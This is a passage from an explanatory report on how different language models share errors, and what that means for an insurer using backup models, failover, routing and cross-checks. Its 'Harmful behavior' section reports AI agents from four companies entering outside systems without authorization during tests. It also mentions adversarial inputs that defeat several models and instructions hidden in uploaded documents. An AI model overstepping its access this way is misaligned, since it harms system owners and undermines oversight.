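The models picked the same wrong option on 18 of the 30 questions that both got wrong, or 60%, compared with 33% by chance. B repeated a smaller share of all A's mistakes, because it correctly answered 20 other questions that A got wrong. Matching wrong answers are the worst case for the insurer, because a handler who sees two identical answers has less reason to doubt them.

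### Results for more than 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of exam questions. One is Stanford University's HELM, and the other is from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | By chance |
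|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options each | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance would predict.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because one builds on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and picked the same wrong option on all but about four of them, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. A customer who bought both for diversity would gain little extra protection against wrong answers.

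The third dataset is closer to office work. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well 60 resumes fit 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations and counted the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusually strict rater would make every model look too generous.

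### Company matters less than accuracy on HELM

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more matching errors. The table applies their estimates for HELM to four kinds of pair. "High" and "low" mean accuracy one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Pair of models | Expected rate of matching when both err |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% |
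| Average accuracy, same company | 62% |
| High accuracy, different companies | 74% |
| Low accuracy, different companies | 52% |

Choosing models from different companies lowers the expected rate of matching errors by only two percentage points, while choosing two highly accurate models raises it by almost 14 points. An insurer that buys the best model from each of two companies should therefore expect their remaining errors to match more often than those of two average models from one company.

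More accurate models make fewer errors, so they aren't a worse choice even if they give the same answer on a larger share of the questions they both get wrong. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and match on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 12% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on 10% and match on 74% of those, they give the same wrong answer on only 7.4%.

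On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a model's origins matter more. Coming from the same company adds 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture adds 7.6, while high accuracy in both models adds about 5. Individuals adapted many of the leaderboard's models from a few base models, so two models on it are more likely to share one.

Kim and colleagues also used the resume task to simulate a job market. Each firm used a model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been a poor fit for the job, but an applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on other models to rank them higher.

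In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, the strongest applicants did best when firms used the latest model from each company. Those models were more correlated than randomly selected ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. So the insurer shouldn't choose a much weaker model B just because it makes unusual mistakes.

### Similarity rises with capability

A second research group reached much the same conclusion with a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the fact that two accurate models agree often even if they are unrelated. If each is right on 90% of questions, chance alone makes both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they have the same result on 82%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

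similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually get the same result on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its first choice.

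Researchers sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were clearly more similar to each other on both sets of questions. Because the comparisons left out pairs from the same developer, the trend can't simply reflect companies releasing several versions of one model.

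Errors in the answer key could explain part of it, though. Suppose an exam has the wrong answer marked as correct on 20 questions, and two good models both pick the answer that is actually right. This counts as 20 identical mistakes. If both models also get 200 other questions wrong, and pick the same wrong answer only by chance, they match on 39% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If they get only 20 others wrong, they match on 67%, even though they are more accurate and no more alike. The size of this effect depends on how many faulty questions the exams contain.

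Shared mistakes also affect models that grade other models. A grader without an answer key tends to accept the wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders they tested gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, with 51% correct against 41%.

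### Hard questions and tempting options

Two models with nothing in common can still get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 900 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are easy and 100 are hard, and models A and B each misread 1% of the easy claims and 41% of the hard ones. Each model then misreads 5% of the claims overall. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, both will be wrong on about 17 claims, nearly seven times the 2.5 expected from their overall error rates alone.

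A tempting wrong option similarly raises the rate of matching. Suppose each question has one wrong option that accounts for three-quarters of a model's errors, and the other two wrong options split the rest equally. Two unrelated models would then match on 59% of the questions they both get wrong, almost exactly the average rate on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much such effects could explain. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The new study used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model answers correctly depends on the model and on the question:

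P(model *j* is right on item *i*) = Φ(*a<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub>* + *d<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's ability, *d<sub>i</sub>* sets how easy the item is, and *a<sub>i</sub>* sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the sum into a probability. Each item is one option of one question, so the method can also account for a particular wrong option being tempting. Any agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as correlation.

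When Jo and colleagues assumed every item was equally difficult, the models looked at least as correlated as in the two earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary between items, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

But a second experiment showed that this method can miss a blind spot that all the models share. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so questions in a shared blind spot just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation, even though those models probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared only as they added other companies' models. A blind spot common to every company's models would stay hidden in the same way. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement,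 so every estimate of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline the researcher chooses.

Goel and colleagues had also looked at question difficulty. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important reason why similarity rises with capability. This is compatible with the other finding, which concerns the overall level of correlation rather than the trend.

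A wrong answer from B does the same harm to the insurer's customer whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a clause is hard to interpret, a third company's model will probably misread it too, and the insurer would do better to rewrite the clause or send such claims to a person. If the cause is shared training, a model with different training may get it right.

### How much pairs differ

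The average across all pairs of models doesn't reliably show how often a particular pair makes the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou studied all 703 pairs among 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6. Each model answered the questions in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair, the researchers counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. They then corrected for chance, using each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models chose each wrong option. On the resulting scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction accounts for tempting wrong options but not for questions that are hard for models in general, because it uses each model's error rate over the whole benchmark.

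To predict which pairs would fail together, Tieman and Markou measured how similarly the models write. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when it compresses them together. If *C* is the compressed length of a text, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is:

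distance = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

If each response compresses to 600 bytes and the two together compress to 900, the distance is (900 − 600) / 600 = 0.5. If the second response added nothing new, the distance would be 0. The researchers also scrambled the bytes of each response and used the result to remove differences that come only from which characters a model uses.

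Chance-corrected shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs on this measure and 0.086, about half as much, among the least similar. It barely varied with similarity of meaning, at 0.141 for the pairs whose responses were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

Pairs of models do differ, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. The measure is also a weak way to choose a backup. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, its rank correlation with shared failure was −0.216, equivalent to about 5% of the remaining variation. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but statistically clear on only four. The result also depends on the adjustment for characters, since without it, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing dissimilar models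 would make a system more reliable.

Calculation tasks provide the best evidence for using a second model. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of October 2025 on 500 everyday problems, and each model solved between 45% and 63% of them. The correlations between pairs of models' right and wrong answers ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. The last two columns below are calculated from those correlations and the models' accuracy.

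| Pair | Correlation | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second got right | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.65 | 23% | 52% |
| ChatGPT-5, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 45% | 63% |

Gemini would have corrected nearly half of ChatGPT's mistakes, partly because it was the more accurate model. Models also sometimes gave different wrong answers to the same problem. For example, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all miscalculated the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% interest, compounded weekly. They gave three different amounts, so anyone comparing them would have known something was wrong.

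The researchers mostly work for Omni Calculator, whose own calculators supplied the answer key. The marking was strict, so a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 counted as wrong. Another problem asked for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy, and the key relied on one rule of thumb. All five models can miss answers like these without sharing any flaw, which would raise the correlations.

Correlations of this size would leave the insurer a modest benefit. With the earlier error rates of 5% for A and 8% for B, correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 mean B is also wrong on 53% to 85% of the claims A gets wrong. The check that catches 60% of A's wrong drafts would then lower the error rate from 5% to between 3.6% and 4.5%, ignoring false alarms. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also reports a limited benefit on programming tasks, where a majority vote among five models' programs captured less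 than half of the gain that independent errors would have allowed.

Insurance claims may differ from exams and calculations, so the insurer should measure the overlap itself. It could give A and B the same 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right decision. If A gets 50 wrong and B repeats 30 of those errors, the estimated overlap is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This estimate is precise enough to rule out independent errors and complete overlap, but not to choose between two candidates for B whose overlap with A is similar.

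### What might cause the shared errors

None of these studies shows by experiment why different companies' models make the same mistakes. Such an experiment would involve training models that differ in only one respect, such as their data, and comparing their mistakes. The existing evidence consists of associations, some much stronger than others.

| Possible cause | How it would produce shared errors | Evidence |
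|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Two developers adapt the same model and keep its mistakes | The best supported. Kim and colleagues found more matching errors among models with the same base architecture, and related Llama models matched almost completely. |
| Question difficulty | Unrelated models fail on the same hard questions | Can account statistically for much of the correlation, but the method may mistake a shared blind spot for difficulty. |
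| Overlapping data | Models learn the same errors from the same web pages | Plausible, but these studies did not test it directly. |
| Training on other models' outputs | A developer trains a model on a rival's answers, including the wrong ones | A proposal. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to reduce this effect, but training on rivals' outputs could remain. |
| Similar fine-tuning | Developers reward the same kinds of answer | Indirect. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions. |

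The idea behind the first row is called the component sharing hypothesis. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work supporting it, which measured the extent to which separate systems that share pre-trained parts reject the same people. A shared base model is also the easiest cause for a customer to investigate, at least when the developer discloses which model it used.

Overlap in training data is harder to investigate from outside. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four language models made closely matching errors when judging features of 300 writing systems. They tended to attribute the same features to writing systems that lacked them, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 between pairs of models. The paper suggests that shared training material is the cause, on the grounds that quirks of each model's design would have produced different patterns. The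 similarity is evidence against a cause specific to one company, but similar fine-tuning at all four could have had the same effect.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It suggests overlapping data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't test them against each other. Chance also contributes to these figures, because two good forecasters who both give an event a 70% probability record the same error if it doesn't happen, even if 70% was the best possible estimate. Architecture alone seems unlikely to explain shared mistakes in general, since a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

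### Harmful behavior

Exams can't show whether models also share harmful behavior, such as taking unauthorized actions. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each entered outside computer systems without authorization during tests. A customer could not have avoided this kind of behavior by switching from one of these companies to another.

The incidents are weaker evidence that the models are alike than they may seem, because the tests themselves may have partly caused some of them. Several involved misconfigured tests, and a test that accidentally leaves a way out gives every capable agent the same opportunity. Some involved the same outside evaluator, so one organization's setup may have contributed to incidents at more than one company. Incident reports also leave out the occasions when an agent stayed within its limits, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of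 shared failure like the one for exam questions.

A faulty test doesn't fully explain the behavior either, since an agent that reliably kept to its task would not have entered someone else's system just because it could. Because this happened at four companies, one developer's training is unlikely to be the only cause. It is not known how often two companies' models would misbehave in the same situation. Exam results are a poor guide, partly because companies set different rules for what their models refuse to do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that an input designed to defeat one model can also defeat others with a similar structure, so attackers can add to the mistakes that models share.

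If the insurer lets its assistant make payments, A and B will use the same payment tool with the same permissions. A $2,000 limit in the payment system itself would apply to both models, even if both tried to make the same unauthorized payment.

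## What changes when the backup model answers

Two models can share the errors that hurt customers but still differ enough in their output to break the software that uses it. Suppose A and B both wrongly refuse the burst-pipe claim because they classify it as a gradual leak. A writes "refuse" in the decision field, the word the insurer's letter template requires, but B writes "declined". Switching to B leaves the customer with the same wrong decision and also makes the letter fail. The exam studies recorded only which option a model picked, so they don't capture such differences.

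### Instructions written for another model

The insurer probably developed its standing instructions by trial and error. When somebody noticed a mistake in A's drafts, they added a sentence to the instructions and checked that A stopped making the mistake, but nobody checked how the new sentence affected B's drafts.

Researchers have automated this kind of tuning with software that rewrites a prompt to raise one model's score. When they try the finished prompt on other models, the results vary a lot. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another model's score in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. The prompt that most improved the score of the model it was tuned for lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

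How well a prompt works on a backup model seems to depend on the model's size. In *PMPO* (2025), a prompt tuned for a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of following directions from 80% to 86%, but lowered that of a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters from 77% to 58%. *PMPO* attributes the drop to small models' difficulty with long or complex instructions. An insurer that picks a small, cheap model as its backup should expect the same problem.

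Short prompts can also fail when they are moved to another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes cutting the worked examples in a prompt to the minimum that one model needed. The version made for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, which met the output requirements 96.7% of the time on average. The version made for Qwen 2.5 32B didn't work on any other model.

A small average effect can hide many changed answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy on a reading test by only 1.4 points on average but changed about 10% of the individual answers. At those rates, almost 100 of 1,000 claim decisions would change, with a net loss of 14 correct ones. The insurer should therefore keep separate instructions for each model and test every fix for A on B as well.

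### Which tool, and with what inputs

Models also differ in how they use tools. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a series of shopping tasks. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, typically searched with short queries, while a larger Qwen model wrote more detailed ones. In one case, the small model's short queries led it to buy the wrong item.

A backup model can make a valid tool call that returns the wrong records. If the primary model looks up past claims by name and policy number but the backup uses only the surname, the backup may get another customer's claims. Its draft could then cite a burst pipe that this customer never had.

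The software around a model can favor one model over another. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score on a coding test by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard Chat Completions format. A router that calls the backup model through the standard format may therefore get worse performance than the model's maker advertises.

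### Valid output with a different meaning

A strict output format lets the insurer list the permitted words, which prevents one model from answering "refuse" where another answers "declined". But the same number can still mean different things depending on which model produced it.

Suppose the assistant enters the amount of an insurance claim, and the payment system then subtracts the customer's $500 deductible. For a $2,000 loss, the main model enters 2,000 and the customer receives $1,500. The backup model subtracts the deductible itself and enters 1,500, so the customer receives $1,000. A format check would accept either amount. A clear field description ("the loss before the deductible") would probably prevent this error, but nobody needed one while the main model was filling in the field.

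Differences in confidence scores are harder to correct. Suppose the insurer sends any draft with a score below 0.8 to a senior handler, and A scores 150 claims in 1,000 below that threshold. If B tends to give higher scores and puts only 20 below it, senior handlers see far fewer drafts just when the less accurate model is in use. The insurer has to set B's threshold using B's own results on old claims.

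### When a model refuses

Claims can describe arson, assaults and overdoses, and a model may decline to work on them. The next step depends on how the refusal reaches the router.

| How the refusal arrives | What the router can do |
|---|---|
| An error from a content filter | Send the request to the next model |
| A normal response with a stop reason that marks a refusal | Send it on, if the router checks for that reason |
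| An ordinary answer that politely declines | Nothing, because it looks like any other answer |

Some routers treat a refusal much like an outage. OpenRouter switches to a backup model by default when a request triggers a moderation flag, as it does for other errors, and its *MessagesFallbackParam* describes the backup as the model to try when the first one "fails or refuses". TheRouter.ai, a different service, lists moderation refusals alongside downtime and rate limits.

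A provider can also switch to a backup within its own range of models. Claude 5 models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, according to *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software. The caller can name other Claude models in advance, and Anthropic's servers then retry the declined request on those. This works only on Anthropic's own API, so an insurer that bought the same Claude model from both Anthropic and Amazon could send each the same request and get an answer from Anthropic but a refusal from Amazon.

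With failover after refusals, a request gets an answer if any model on the list accepts it. If A declines requests on 12 claims in 1,000 and B accepts 9 of those, the handlers see only 3 refusals. Adding a third model could lower that number but not raise it. In effect, the most permissive model's policy applies to every case, even if the insurer chose A partly for its caution.

Passing a refused claim to B is convenient when A's filter has misjudged an ordinary injury claim, but dangerous when the filter was right. For example, if somebody had hidden instructions to the assistant in an uploaded repair bill, the router would pass the same bill to B. Since the router can't distinguish the two cases, the insurer would do better to limit failover to outages and send refused claims to staff, who would have little extra work at twelve claims in 1,000.

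### Taking over in the middle of a conversation

An outage may interrupt a claim halfway, so B has to continue a conversation that A began. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested such handovers at the British bank NatWest in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. One model wrote every turn except the last, which a second model wrote. The researchers compared the result with the second model's score when it had written the whole conversation. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models, with 200 conversations per pair for each task.

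| | Questions about a passage (CoQA) | Accumulating rules on wording and format (Multi-IF) |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Word overlap with the correct last answer | Share of conversations that satisfy every rule |
| Pairs with a statistically clear change | 16 of 72 | 18 of 72 |
| Better / worse | 9 / 7 | 16 / 2 |
| Largest gain | 4.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Largest loss | 4.5 points | 7.6 points |

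Chance alone would make about four of the 72 pairs show a clear difference, so handovers do have an effect, and it is often a good one. The gains on the second task need some caution because 13 of the 16 went to two models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and because the score partly reflects how well the first model had followed the earlier rules.

In this pair, the loss depends on which model is the backup. Gemini 3 Flash lost 6.1 points when it took over from GPT-5-mini, whereas GPT-5-mini lost 0.5 points when it took over from Gemini 3 Flash.

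On the first task, the second model could still read the whole passage, but Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead of going back to the text. If A has already told the handler that the leak was gradual, B may build on that, even if B would have read the claim correctly had it started fresh. A handover can create a shared error that comparing the two models on separate claims would not have predicted.

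Longer tasks leave more room for this. Choi and colleagues switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks and found that the new model tended to pick up the old one's habits. They placed each habit on a scale:

shift = (new model after the switch − new model alone) / (old model alone − new model alone)

For example, if the old model's search queries average 10 words, the new model's normally average 4, and the new model's average 8.5 after the switch, the shift is (8.5 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.75. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the new model fully matches the old one on this measure.

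The effect on performance depended on which model was stronger. The table shows what percentage of the remaining tasks the new model completed, grouped by how much of the history it received.

| Switch | Full history | History without the reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
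| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

A weak model taking over from a strong one did best with the full history, while a strong model taking over from a weak one did best with a summary. The effect went in the same direction when the researchers compared only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures, so inherited mistakes were not the only cause.

Every outage causes two handovers, from A to B and then back to A, and the second is easy to forget. If B is the weaker model, it should receive A's full conversation when A goes down. When A returns, it may copy B's habits from the conversation, so the insurer could give A a summary instead or let B finish the claims it has started. The evidence for this comes from a few models on tasks unlike insurance, so the insurer should test both options.

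Old tool calls in the conversation history can also make the backup model's new calls fail. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an article from vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, describes a case with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 expects each earlier call to have a label such as `functions.search:0`. If the history came from another system and contained `search:0` instead, Kimi K2 could copy that format and label a new call `search:2`, which vLLM then discarded. Moonshot's own service avoids this by relabeling the earlier calls before the model reads them.

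### The same open-weight model at different hosts

If B is the same model from a second provider, most of these differences should disappear. Some remain with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, because each provider sets up the model in its own way.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test for this. They asked a host and a copy of the published model to continue the same 25 Wikipedia passages, ten times each on average. The test counts the positions at which two continuations have the same character. In simplified form:

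distance = match within the original's answers + match within the host's answers − 2 × match between the two

If two answers from the same source match at 30 positions on average, but an answer from the original and one from the host match at only 22, the distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If the host and the original behave identically, the distance should be close to 0.

"Model Equality Testing" reports tests of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine providers in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them differed from the versions Meta published. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

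A different answer isn't always worse. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on a coding test. *DiFR* (2025), a later check of Llama 3.1 8B hosts, also warns that a divergence can come from poor service or a harmless formatting difference.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used one-word answers to questions such as "Name a bird" to audit 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter. Of these, 92 matched their advertised model, although 22 of the 96 differed detectably from other hosts of the same model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. When Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a host, four came back with that endpoint's token counts. The provider replied that it was serving the official Llama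 release but didn't address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

Outright substitution was rare in this audit, and differences more often came from settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints and never did at three. Hosts may also add their own text to the input. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of input tokens a host reports with the number the official format should produce. According to Parikh, 44% of the 75 endpoints in that scan departed from the official format, and some had hidden instructions.

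Numerical precision is another cause of differences between endpoints running the same model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The six that ran it at 8-bit precision scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test than the 13 that ran it at 16-bit, and 9 points lower on a harder one, AIME 2025. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. The paper also gives two different figures for the widest gap between endpoints. Scores on simple general-knowledge questions did not differ, so a quick check with easy claims could miss the loss.

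A larger failure came from the chat template, which turns a list of messages into the single text a model reads. In a test of 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 in a first attempt on vLLM. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. With this and other problems fixed, 1,007 of 1,325 attempted calls were valid. Many of the invalid calls used tools that appeared in the history but weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls.

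Epoch AI found several simpler faults when it ran the same test through different hosts. Some hosts cut answers off below the length they advertised. One host never received the reasoning setting, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high. Newer models fared worse than established ones. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong status codes and empty error messages as other possible faults. A router that relies on those codes may fail to switch hosts. Li and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they did not test answer quality.

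Moonshot AI now publishes a test for hosts of its models. It complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers. The broader version of the test, described in Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. Moonshot's own scores are the reference for several of these tests. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it gains when other hosts look unreliable, but the vLLM results show that the problem is real.

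The tool-call part is the most useful one for the insurer to copy. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it replays a fixed set of conversations and compares the host's tool calls with the official service's. One score measures whether the model makes a call when it should, and another measures whether the inputs fit the tool's description.

### The insurer's acceptance test

The insurer can build a similar test from the 1,000 old claims it used to measure overlap. It can send them to B through the router, with B's own instructions and a payment tool that moves no money. Before looking at the results, it decides that B may handle a type of claim only if B gets at most 10% of those decisions wrong, refuses at most 2% and makes valid tool calls on at least 98%. A tool call is valid only if it uses the right tool with the right customer and amount.

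The results below are invented, but they match the earlier error rates of 5% for A and 8% for B.

| Type of claim | Cases | A wrong | B wrong | B refuses | B's valid tool calls | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden water damage | 300 | 12 (4%) | 15 (5%) | 0% | 99% | B drafts |
| Gradual leaks | 200 | 10 (5%) | 12 (6%) | 0% | 99% | B drafts |
| Theft | 300 | 12 (4%) | 18 (6%) | 1% | 98% | B drafts |
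| Injuries to visitors | 200 | 16 (8%) | 35 (17.5%) | 7% | 96% | Staff draft |

B's overall error rate of 8% would have passed, even though B is poor on injury claims. On the other three types of claim, B is nearly as good as A. If staff handle the injury claims, B's error rate on the rest is 5.6%.

Each type needs enough cases to estimate its error rate. With 12 errors in 200 cases, the measured rate is 6%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate is probably below 10%. With 1 error in 20, the measured rate is slightly lower, at 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 25%.

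The test should also include conversations that A began. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through the backup before relying on it, recording which model wrote each turn, and watching the first turns after a switch. The insurer could cut 200 old conversations at the point where the handler asks for a decision and have B continue them. If B does clearly worse than it does on new claims, the insurer should have B restart interrupted claims from the original documents.

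The insurer also needs a limit on B's errors during an outage, because the claims may be unlike those in the test. Suppose handlers correct every wrong draft they see, and the insurer stops using B after more than 12 corrections in 100 drafts. Staff then draft the remaining claims themselves until A returns. If B performs as tested, with about 6% of its drafts wrong, it would exceed the limit less than 1% of the time. If its error rate has risen to 17.5%, it would exceed the limit about nine times in ten.

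### Testing again after an update

The results apply to one version of B with one set of instructions at one host. Suppose a new version corrects 30 of B's 80 mistakes and makes 20 new ones. Its overall error rate falls from 8% to 7%, so its maker can fairly call it an improvement. But if all 20 new mistakes are on theft claims and none of the corrected ones were, B now gets 38 of the 300 theft claims wrong, or almost 13%, and staff should take over theft claims too.

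An update to A also calls for rerunning part of the test, even if B hasn't changed. The new version of A will write different conversations for B to continue. It may also make different mistakes, which B could repeat more or less often than the old ones.

Some changes are not announced. The vLLM fixes raised Kimi K2's valid tool calls more than fourfold without retraining the model, and a faulty software update could lower them. In Parikh's audit, the developer's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers that looked more like those of a later release in two of three runs, though added text could also explain that. The audit took almost 37,000 short requests and cost $7.20, so the insurer could afford to send B a few dozen such requests every day and repeat the full test whenever the answers shift.

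## How several models can be used to check an answer

Tests on old claims show how often B is wrong, but they can't identify which of today's drafts is wrong. Failover can't either, because it never sends B a claim that A has answered. To catch Tuesday's refusal, the insurer has to check A's draft before it takes effect. It could compare A's answer with B's, take a majority vote of three models' answers, have B review A's draft, or test the draft with something other than a language model.

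### Two models answer and a person settles disagreements

The insurer's software sends each claim and the policy text to models A and B, without giving either model the other's answer. If the two decisions match, the draft goes to the handler as usual. If they differ, a senior handler reads the claim and decides.

Software can only compare answers that have a fixed form. Two letters refusing the same insurance claim will rarely have the same wording, so the insurer should compare the decision, the policy clause it relies on and the amount.

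In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with four options each, B was also wrong on 30 of the 50 claims that A got wrong, and picked the same wrong option as A on 18 of those. If B also gets 50 other claims wrong, in line with its 8% error rate, comparing their answers gives the following results.

| Result | Claims | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 900 | The draft goes through |
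| One right, one wrong | 70 | The senior handler decides |
| Both wrong in different ways | 12 | The senior handler decides |
| Both wrong in the same way | 18 | The wrong draft goes through |

The senior handler reads 82 claims, and 18 wrong drafts get through instead of the 50 from A alone. If the senior handler misjudges one in ten of the disputed claims, the total rises to about 26.

With a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so all 30 shared mistakes would go undetected. Asking for the clause and the amount as well makes two wrong answers more likely to differ. It also creates some needless disagreements, for example when the models cite different clauses that both support the right decision.

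The amount of work for staff depends heavily on the task. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), two models with different designs disagreed on 4.1% of the examples in one task and 26.8% in another.

A senior handler who reads a model's answer before judging the dispute may simply go along with it. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a system for extracting data from historical documents shows the human jury both conflicting outputs to reduce this risk. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), the human annotator labeled 40 public comments before seeing any model's output, then saw all the labels from four models, each with a supporting quotation, and could change the original label. The insurer could use this method for its largest claims, where the extra reading time is easiest to justify.

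Some organizations have decided that a second model adds too little. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that accepts a label when its one model is highly confident and otherwise asks a person. If the person disagrees with the model, a second person casts the deciding vote. The developers considered using more models instead of people, but a second or third model often gave the same label as the first.

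### Three models vote

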